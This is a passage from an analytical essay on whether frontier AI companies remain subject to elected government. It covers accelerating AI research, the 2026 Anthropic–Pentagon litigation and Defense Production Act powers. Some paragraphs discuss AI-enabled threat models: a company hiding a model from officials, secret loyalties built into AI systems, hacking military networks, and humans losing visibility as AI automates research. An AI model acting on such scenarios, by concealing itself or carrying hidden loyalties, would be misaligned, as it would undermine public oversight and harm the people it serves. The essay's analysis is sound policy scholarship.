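A doubling is a long way from the illustration's factor of ten. It is easy to confuse the two, because some reports do mention a tenfold or twelvefold speed-up. Those figures describe how much faster researchers work, while the illustration is about how much faster models improve. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how the two are related:

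1. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in results, which gives 4 to 9 times.
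3. Researchers use up the easy discoveries first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough guess for today is 10 times.

In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People often misjudge their own productivity, so the match only mildly supports Cotra's guess.

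Whether the acceleration will feed itself is a separate question. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, built a model to answer it. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if a company added no more staff or computing power. In their baseline model this happens when

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

Each letter stands for an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. *a* is the direct effect of today's algorithms on the rate at which researchers find improvements. In most industries *a* is well below 1, because good ideas get harder to find. *b* is the effect of more capable AI on that rate, and *c* is the effect of better algorithms on how capable the AI is. Multiplying *b* by *c* gives the strength of the loop in which AI improves AI. If the total is below 1, a burst of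 progress dies down unless the company keeps adding people or chips.

Using the data available in September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimated the actual gain since coding agents arrived at 9 per cent, and concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough but appeared to be strengthening. In a note for METR (2026), two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

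This result is compatible with METR's later finding that progress had doubled, since AI can make research much faster without starting a process that needs no further input. It also helps the companies' defenders less than it first appears to, because enforcement could come too late even if a burst of progress faded after a year, and AI companies are still adding staff and chips.

### What might hold the leader back

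Defenders of the companies can point out that rivals have stayed close. Anthropic is not the only company whose research is speeding up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. As long as several companies have similar systems, the government can replace one supplier with another and use one company's AI to examine another's. The government then depends less on any one company, and a company would find it harder to resist enforcement. But competition does not help officials who act too slowly, because they would fall behind several companies at once.

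It is also hard to know how close the rivals are. Public comparisons use released models, and Rodriguez reports that Anthropic had three internal models better than any the public had seen. The Indian Express puts the end of their training between July and October 2026. Other companies may also have unreleased models, so the gap could be wider or narrower than it looks. Cotra doubts that anyone could keep the companies level on purpose, and notes that a tighter race would leave each of them less time for safety work. She would rather make them sell any model they use internally, with an outside body to verify it.

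Physical limits are another reason to doubt that a company could pull ahead so fast. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks, including shortages of computing power for experiments, good data and human judgement about which ideas are worth trying. Algorithms have historically improved alongside growth in computing power, and limits on electricity and capital may slow that growth.

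If we extend Cotra's simple formula, making AI models improve ten times as fast while computing power grows as before would require algorithms to improve roughly 15 to 19 times as fast and researchers to work some 200 to 360 times as fast, even if discoveries did not become harder to find. Cotra does not extend the formula that far, and one this crude may well break down there. Still, it suggests that the illustration's factor of ten would require researchers to work at least 20 times as fast as Cotra roughly guesses they do today.

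METR found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks that would slow progress over the next year, so these limits may only apply later. They weaken the fear of armed resistance most, because armed resistance would depend on factories. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI might become very good at improving algorithms without becoming as good at everything else. An AI company could then improve quickly on research benchmarks and still be unable to equip an army. But a company does not need a factory to hide a model from officials, make an agency dependent on it, or hack into a military network.

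The need for employees' cooperation is probably the strongest check at present. METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without people, and OpenAI says humans are still central to its research. Forethought's researchers thought in 2025 that it would be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, partly because it would take so much technical work. Outside the companies, Davidson says American soldiers are strongly opposed to breaking the law and loyal to the Constitution. An executive who wanted to defy the government would have to persuade or deceive many people, any of whom could resign or go to the authorities.

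But handing human work to AI weakens this check as it speeds up research. The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Employees might lose much of their power to object before they lose their jobs. According to Zinner, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that as it uses Claude to speed up its own work, it "may lose visibility across certain processes", which people might then find difficult to understand or control. Staff who cannot follow what their company's systems are doing can refuse or report little of it.

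## The case that obeying officials is not answering to elected authority

Anthropic's compliance with the Commerce Secretary's order in June 2026 is evidence for the reply from existing law, because it suggests that the state can make an AI company obey, but it does not show that the public was in charge.

According to the objection from official discretion, if officials can punish an AI company for reasons of their own, its obedience shows that it is subject to those officials, and the public may have no control over it through law. Suppose a town's food inspector can close only restaurants that break the council's hygiene rules. Owners who do what he tells them are following the council's rules. If he could close any restaurant he liked, owners would also obey demands that had nothing to do with hygiene, and their obedience would no longer mean they were following the council's rules.

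These officials serve an elected President whom voters can remove, as a defender of the companies can point out. This check is real but weak, since few people will choose a President for how his officials treated one software supplier. Voters also elect Congress, which writes the rules the President is supposed to carry out. An official who punishes a company on grounds that Congress never enacted is backed by only part of the elected government.

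Officials can have this kind of discretion in two ways. They may exceed the law until a court stops them, or Congress may have written a law so broad that they can punish almost any supplier without exceeding it, in which case a court can do little. The US government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 led to one ruling that officials had broken the law and another that they had stayed within it.

### The argument over Anthropic's refusal

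The dispute began because Anthropic would not let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February the Pentagon moved to blacklist the company, and commentators argued about who should have given way.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thought the government was bound to react. Gruber (2026) reproduces the core of his argument. Thompson considers international law a function of power, since the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared AI to nuclear weapons. To the extent that Amodei is right, Thompson reasons, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the US military. Thompson accepts that current models are not that powerful, but if they are heading there, he sees only two options: either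 Anthropic accepts a subservient position and leaves decisions about how its models are used to Congress and the President, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

The journalist Nilay Patel called this a case for fascism. Gruber read it as a case against "corporatocracy", in which the chief executives of defence contractors would set defence policy. But he also noticed that Congress was absent from the affair. That poses a problem for Thompson's first option, because in February only the executive branch had asked Anthropic for anything.

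Palmer Luckey, the founder of the military contractor Anduril, based his criticism on democracy. According to Wiblin (2026), he asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Even a contract term that forbids targeting innocent civilians requires somebody to judge who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. A supplier that takes part in those judgements is helping to decide government policy.

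Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, answered both men in late March. He grants that Thompson may be right about how powerful states behave, but argues that Thompson moves from predicting coercion to telling people to accept it. A harmful or unlawful act is not acceptable just because it was predictable. Wiblin also doubts that fear of a rival power explains the Pentagon's actions. Officials with that fear would presumably have regulated the whole industry, guarded against designs leaking to China and asked Congress for legislation. Instead they punished one company over a contract and did business with its competitors.

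Wiblin argues against Luckey that democracy includes the right to refuse, and that a state that can force anyone to accept its offers, on any subject, is closer to China or North Korea than to a democracy. He accepts that a supplier's scruples could be a good reason for the Pentagon to end a contract and look elsewhere, but says a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual limits as a guard against a less scrupulous successor. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants.

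The poll is the weakest part of Wiblin's case, because neither Anthropic nor the respondents held any office. The right to refuse is more persuasive, but how much more depends on whether anyone else can supply what the company withholds. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said in an interview recorded in March (Hoover Institution, 2026) that Claude was then the only large language model available on classified systems. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho, 2026) reports that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on those systems, so Anthropic's refusal delayed the military somewhat. If a company alone held decisive power, its refusal would deny the state something that nobody else could supply. Wiblin's argument is therefore a better defence of Anthropic's conduct in this dispute than of private control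 of decisive AI.

### The contract dispute

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited the two contested uses. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

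That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI would make possible. Ball illustrates the surveillance concern with a weather app that records its users' locations. The app's maker sells the data, and the government can legally buy it. Until recently agencies had too few analysts to study everyone in such data, but AI could do the work of millions of analysts. Ball also says that, in practice, the administration decides what is lawful until a court or someone else stops it.

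On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. By an account the government did not dispute, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or perhaps compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to its terms.

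### The orders of 27 February

On Friday afternoon, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He allowed the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. He justified this with a version of the legitimacy objection, writing that the President and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

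Hegseth's order covered far more than military purchases. Amazon and Google, which are Pentagon contractors, also supply Anthropic's cloud computing. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, pointed out that Anthropic would lose the computing power it needs if the two companies obeyed. An official tried to use Anthropic's dependence on its suppliers without a court order, and the statute he relied on did not authorize him to.

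Agencies began to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, the General Services Administration suspended it on a platform that serves other agencies, and State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic "per POTUS". Endrias and Rozenshtein found no statute authorizing the government-wide ban. Rozenshtein later filed a brief on Anthropic's side, as Ball did, so neither is neutral. But Lin also held that most of the agencies had acted unlawfully.

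The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, finished a four-page risk memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed formal designations under two statutes the next day. 10 U.S.C. 3252 lets him keep a supplier out of the Pentagon's national security systems. 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers procurement across the government. Endrias and Rozenshtein knew of only one earlier public use of these powers, a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

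### Two lawsuits

Anthropic challenged each designation separately on 9 March. Lin heard the challenge to the section 3252 designation, the President's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. On 26 March she issued a preliminary injunction blocking all three while the case continued. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it (quoted in AP, 2026). She delayed the injunction for a week so that the government could appeal. The government appealed but never asked for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed that the appeal should wait for the other case.

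That case went directly to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which reviews designations under section 4713. On 8 April its judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed the prospect of judges managing the military's access to AI during an active conflict against "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). From early April, Anthropic was therefore protected from one designation but not the other.

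Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects, and had denied it a hearing before penalising it. She also found that section 3252 did not apply to the company and that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors' private dealings with it. By then the government had largely abandoned the main claim in Michael's memo, that Anthropic might have a back door into Claude, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin cancelled the designation and the ban on contractors and permanently barred their enforcement, but left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from someone else.

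On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Hegseth had acted within section 4713 and the Constitution, so the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in their work for the department. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) remarks that the government "only had to win once". That is true of the Pentagon's own supply chain, but Anthropic's victory in California still matters because it removed the government-wide ban and the order that might have made the company lose its cloud providers.

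Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

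### Why the courts could disagree

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the statutes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) describes how the D.C. Circuit compared them. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it, which suggests hostile intent. Section 4713 concerns "any person" who may do such things or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Katsas read "manipulate" as a neutral word that covers what a supplier does to a product for any reason. On his reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to decline certain tasks.

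| Question | California court, section 3252 | D.C. Circuit, section 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can pose the risk? | An adversary | Any person |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Why did officials act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic need a hearing first? | Yes; the government had shown no urgency | No; a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
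| Who won? | Anthropic, on nearly every claim | The government, on every claim |

The two readings are compatible. The D.C. Circuit even said Lin had reasonably found no bad motive on Anthropic's part. But the courts' disagreement about retaliation and due process cannot be explained by the statutes, since the same Constitution applied in both cases.

One reason is that the two courts were reviewing different acts. Lin was reviewing a government-wide ban and an attempt to stop private companies from trading with Anthropic. The Pentagon could have changed suppliers without either. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a procurement decision, and a disagreement over contract terms is an ordinary reason for such a decision.

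The judges also drew opposite conclusions from similar evidence. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin took this as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage and were making a public example of a company they still wanted to deal with. The D.C. Circuit noted that the Pentagon kept seeking Anthropic's business after the company published calls for limits on AI, and inferred that the company's speech had not been the problem. Lin's inference fits better with the posts of 27 February, which attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and politics at length. Still, the company expressed the same two limits in its contract position and its public statements, so it is hard to say whether officials were reacting to the position or the statements.

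The D.C. Circuit's reading gives officials considerable discretion. National Law Review suggests that a software company could now qualify as a risk because it can cut off a customer who has not paid or send out updates. OpenAI might qualify too, since Ball describes its arrangement with the Pentagon as relying on technical safeguards that could let the model itself refuse a request for mass surveillance. If training Claude to decline tasks is manipulation, training OpenAI's models to do so presumably is too, yet the Pentagon has designated only Anthropic. In a dissent reported in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that a contractor would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

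A defender of the companies can say that Congress chose the words "any person", and that elected legislators gave officials any wide powers they have. If Katsas has read the statute correctly, this is a fair answer to the charge that Hegseth acted lawlessly. But the defender also concedes much of the objection, because Congress would then have authorized the Defense Secretary to exclude suppliers and left him to decide what they must do to avoid exclusion.

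### The government's reasons

The government had better arguments than the posts of 27 February suggest. Even Endrias and Rozenshtein accept that a supplier that can restrict its product's use during a military operation may be a single point of failure, whatever its intentions. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If he is right, a commander might have had to call a private company during an attack.

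Two incidents added to the government's worries, though both look minor. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the government acted that the company did not object to that use.

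The government's position can also be defended on democratic grounds. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials accountable to the President and the American people. Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, said much the same in an April post carried in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026). Critics of the companies who share Luckey's worry should take this argument seriously. If they think private firms should not hold decisive military power, it is odd for them to object when an elected government refuses to let one of those firms set conditions on a war.

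These are good reasons for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, and they may justify keeping it out of weapons systems that other contractors build. They do not explain why a defence contractor should stop using Claude in its private business, or why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to give it up. The designations also did nothing to limit private power, since Anthropic kept its models, staff and computers while the government reduced its own access to them. By April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with advanced hacking skills.

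### The threat of October

By October 2026 Michael was also a member of the President's task force on superintelligence. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that in an interview that month he vowed to use executive tools, including export controls, against AI companies that did not cooperate. The warning was credible because the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models for more than two weeks in June.

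A company can read a statute and work out whether it complies, but it cannot do this with an official's demand to cooperate, because the official also decides what satisfies the demand. Republican political theorists call being subject to such power "domination", even if nobody ever uses the power.

The Cato Institute responded that the executive can impose heavy sanctions on an AI company without being bound by a specific statute or fixed criteria, and that because the executive need not publish its reasons, the company has nothing to challenge in court. Cato worries that a President could use export controls to punish a company whose chatbot he considers "too woke". It interprets Michael's remark as jawboning, which means using threats instead of legal orders to apply pressure.

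Some of this is overstated. Export controls have a statutory basis, and Anthropic did get judges to examine the Pentagon's reasons under two other laws. Cato makes a stronger point when it says that no statute sets out when officials may use these powers against an AI company for failing to cooperate. Informal pressure is also much harder to challenge than a formal designation. Ball says Anthropic has alleged that officials phoned its customers and encouraged them to stop doing business with it, which he calls very hard to sue over.

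### Whether judicial review is enough

A defender's best answer to the objection is that Anthropic sued and partly won, whereas no court in the second imaginary town would have heard the restaurant owner. If judges can make officials justify their decisions and can overturn the ones officials can't justify, then both companies and officials are subject to law.

The record gives this answer some support, because the courts were reasonably quick to stop acts that plainly exceeded the law. Anthropic's final victory came exactly six months after the President's post, but Lin had issued her injunction 17 days after the company sued, and the GSA then restored Claude to its platform.

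Relief was slower to reach the company's customers. More than 100 businesses had already contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner had switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. An injunction does not require a customer to come back. Anthropic got no interim relief under section 4713. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days from early March to remove Anthropic's products, so if nothing interrupted that period, it ended before the D.C. Circuit ruled.

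Anthropic could afford to wait. It says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, but Harris and Cho report that its annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May. A smaller company that depended on defence work might not have lasted six months. Even a large one could lose its place if the penalty cut off its computing power for half a year, because the leading AI companies are only a few months apart.

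Faster court review matters less when the statute gives officials wide discretion, because the court would only have reached the same answer sooner. In the D.C. Circuit's ruling, for example, the majority treated procedural failings as harmless because a prior hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision, according to Anthropic's petition, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In a brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials object that the decision came before its rationale. They warn that the ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor". Congress could narrow section 4713 or require a hearing before officials exclude an American supplier, and either change would address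 the objection better than faster rulings would.

Judges also see only the cases that companies bring. Anthropic had the money to sue and was willing to risk further retaliation. A company that changes its policy after hearing Michael's warning will have no order to challenge, and the public may never learn what officials asked it to do.

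## What the Defense Production Act can compel

The supply-chain risk designation took Claude away from the Pentagon. In February 2026 Hegseth also threatened the opposite, saying he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. Of the statutes cited in the reply from existing law, this Act comes closest to letting elected government command a company's work, but how far it supports the reply depends on what officials may order under it.

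### The Act's working parts

Congress passed the Act in September 1950, a few months into the Korean War, and gave the President seven sets of powers. Three years later it let four of them expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. Those four were the powers to requisition property, to cap prices and wages, to settle labour disputes and to control consumer and property loans. The remaining powers are in Titles I, III and VII.

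Under section 101 of Title I, the President can require a company to perform a defence contract before any other, even if other customers ordered first. He can make a company accept a contract it does not want, if it is capable of the work. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities", which means deciding who gets them and for what purpose. A company that misses a commercial delivery because it obeyed an order is not liable to the customer.

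Under Title III, the government can lend to companies, guarantee their loans or promise to buy their output so that they expand production, but no company has to accept. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a recent use of Title III to support a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

Section 705, in Title VII, lets the President demand information he needs to administer the Act. He can require reports, subpoena records, take sworn testimony and inspect premises. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. In November 2026 the Pentagon and the Commerce Department announced a study of this general kind, a survey of about 500 manufacturers on what holds back 3D printing in the defence industry (listed by Newsroom America).

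All these powers depend on the Act's broad definition of "national defense", which covers military and energy production, military aid to other countries, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness, the protection of critical infrastructure and any directly related activity. The original definition, quoted in testimony to the House Financial Services Committee (2025), mainly covered the operations of the armed forces and of other agencies with defence work. Grabow (2026) argues in a Cato Institute essay, *The Defense Production Act*, that this expansion has turned a law for mobilising industry in wartime into a general tool for presidents to intervene in the economy. A frontier AI company would struggle to show that its work falls outside the definition, especially if the military already uses its models.

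The broad definition leaves much of the decision to the President. Congress originally oversaw the Act through a joint committee drawn from its standing committees, but the joint committee stopped operating in 1977.

Wilfully disobeying a Title I order or a section 705 demand is a crime, punishable under the Act by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. By May 2026, Anthropic was taking in $10,000 about every seven seconds. General sentencing law allows larger fines for companies, but executives would probably worry more about prison. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and defying it would be contempt of court.

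Most of these powers are temporary. The stopgap law of September 2026 extends them to 11 December 2026, according to the text Congress had the day before the President signed it. A pending House bill would add five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Congress has let the Act lapse before, from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and again in October and November 2025.

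If the Act lapsed again, the government could no longer use it to issue orders, provide financial support or demand information. But the Congressional Research Service notes that four sections have no expiry date. They limit wage and price controls, protect companies from lawsuits for obeying orders, allow voluntary agreements between firms, and provide for review of foreign investment. Only the last gives officials much power over an unwilling AI company, and it applies only where a foreign investor is involved.

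### From reporting rules to a threat

The Biden administration used the Act on AI developers only to require information. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required reports from companies that were training very large models or planned to. The threshold for most models was 10²⁶ calculations during training, and it was lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

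The order gave officials no power to act on what they learned. A company that reported an alarming test result had met its duty and could keep training the same model.

Hegseth's threat went much further than Biden's reporting rules. In January 2026 he had told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days, which conflicted with Anthropic's two restrictions. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein analysed the threat the day after Hegseth made it, in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), and assumed that Hegseth meant the compulsory powers in Title I. Rozenshtein points out that Republicans had called even Biden's rules overreach.

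Hegseth did not carry out the threat and chose the supply-chain risk designation instead. Rozenshtein had already said that the two measures were hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger to national defence and the other as indispensable. Both can be true, since a government may worry about a supplier it cannot do without, but an official who believes both still has to decide whether to keep the product or remove it.

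### What the Pentagon could have demanded

Rozenshtein argues that no general answer exists to whether the Act reaches Anthropic, because the law differs for each thing the government might demand.

The least intrusive demand is for the same product other customers get, but sooner. If Anthropic's servers were busy, it would have to process the Pentagon's requests before anyone else's. The government has a strong case for this power, because agencies regularly use priority orders for defence purchases, including software and computing services, and neither side disputed it in February.

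The central demand in the dispute was that Anthropic drop its two contractual limits on the use of Claude, leaving the model itself unchanged. The outcome depends on whether this would be the same product Anthropic already sells. The government could argue that it would, because the weights and capabilities are identical and only the contract differs. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone.

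The government could make this demand in two ways, and neither is certain to work. If it uses a priority order, Commerce Department regulations allow a company to refuse a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". That helps Anthropic, whose terms for the Pentagon had always included the two limits. But Commerce can direct otherwise, so the administration that wants the product can remove the company's ground for refusing it.

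If the government uses the allocation power instead, it can cite wording that lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Rozenshtein thinks this language arguably favours the government, though he cites Charlie Bullock, a co-author of the Institute for Law & AI's memo, as saying that neither side has a clearly winning argument. Rozenshtein does not discuss the same Commerce regulations' instruction that officials allocate a resource only when priority orders cannot meet defence needs or would badly disrupt normal supply. Anthropic could argue that neither condition applied in February, because the Pentagon had an adequate supply of Claude and wanted different terms.

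Retraining would be the most intrusive demand. The government would order Anthropic to produce a version of Claude without the safety behaviour the company had trained into it. This looks much more like a new product, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act can require one. James Baker, a former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces, notes that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security think it can, but he argues that Congress would have needed to clearly grant such a broad power in the law. By default, the regulations also let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply.

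The government does have a textual argument for compelling retraining, because the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. It also has a partial precedent. In 2020 the first Trump administration invoked the Act to have General Motors make ventilators, which the company did not normally produce. But General Motors was already preparing to make them and did not fight the order in court, so the case offers little evidence of what judges would allow.

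Rozenshtein compares retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused the request, saying that Congress had chosen not to grant such authority. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general statute that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. The Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion, so the government would start with a stronger case against Anthropic than it had against Apple. A court might still hesitate to make a company build something that contradicts its own product's design.

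The government would very probably win on priority, could win on the usage terms, and would more likely than not lose on retraining. Rozenshtein gives no odds. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have had little occasion to interpret it.

### Two constitutional arguments

Under the *major questions doctrine*, courts don't read a statute as giving the executive a power of vast economic or political importance unless it does so clearly. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine in striking down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. He thinks it would be of little use in challenging a priority order, because Congress plainly authorised such orders, but would make each more ambitious reading of the Act harder to defend.

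The government could reply that the Act exists to direct the economy, so compelling companies under it is unsurprising. It could add that the major questions doctrine may not apply to national security at all, a position Justice Brett Kavanaugh took in a 2025 opinion. An order to one company about one contract might also seem too small to count as a major question. The doctrine would be a greater obstacle to general public control of AI, such as a scheme to restrict which models every American company may train, than to Hegseth's demand.

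The First Amendment argument against forced retraining is that, if a company's choices about how its model should behave are editorial, making it remove the behaviours it chose may compel it to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some decisions by websites about what to display are protected expression, even when software carries them out. Several justices questioned how far this protection extends, and Rozenshtein calls its application to model training unsettled.

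The argument seems weaker for a model that only the Pentagon would use. Nobody would take a military targeting system's output as Anthropic's opinion, and the company could still offer its usual Claude to everyone else. The argument would be stronger if the government dictated what a public chatbot may say. Either way, it differs from the retaliation claim that Judge Lin upheld in August.

Bullock expects that a company that received a Title I order would comply under protest, because refusal is a crime, and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. But officials might get what they wanted without issuing an order. "Sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage", Baker writes, and Rozenshtein suggests that the legal uncertainty may have been the point of Hegseth's threat.

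### The Nvidia report

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, resigned in a personal scandal in November 2026, and the board reinstated him 11 days later, on 23 November. That month the *Washington Post*, citing three unnamed people, reported that Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and others had discussed before the reinstatement whether using the Act as leverage could help bring him back, although the matter had little to do with production.

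The Pentagon denies the newspaper's account. *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026) reports that an unnamed official said the conversations "never happened" and that none of Hegseth, Feinberg and Emil Michael had made such a proposal. Even if the account is right, the idea may have gone no further than discussion. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* relays that it was unclear whether officials had passed anything on to Nvidia or the President, and that the board, according to a person familiar with its thinking, did not see the discussions as a threat. President Trump did press for Huang's return by other means. He confirmed calling into a board meeting, according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*.

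The Act gives nobody the power to choose a company's chief executive. But one of the three sources, an administration official, said the government could have made Nvidia shift more production to military projects, which would have cut into its profits, unless the board reappointed Huang.

Such a threat would rest on the best-established part of the Act. If the Pentagon ordered more chips from Nvidia and asked to be supplied first, this would look like any other priority order, and Nvidia would have to prove that officials wanted something else. Section 101 refers to contracts that the President "deems necessary or appropriate", and judges are usually reluctant to question his view of what defence requires. Officials could therefore use a clear, lawful power that Congress gave them to make demands it never approved.

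### Seizing a company's property

If orders failed, the President might want to take over the company's computers. The leading case on seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, so President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three.

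Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the President's power to issue such an order had to come from either an act of Congress or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Five years earlier, Congress had considered giving the President power to seize businesses in labour disputes and had decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become more influential than Black's. In his view, the President's power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's will.

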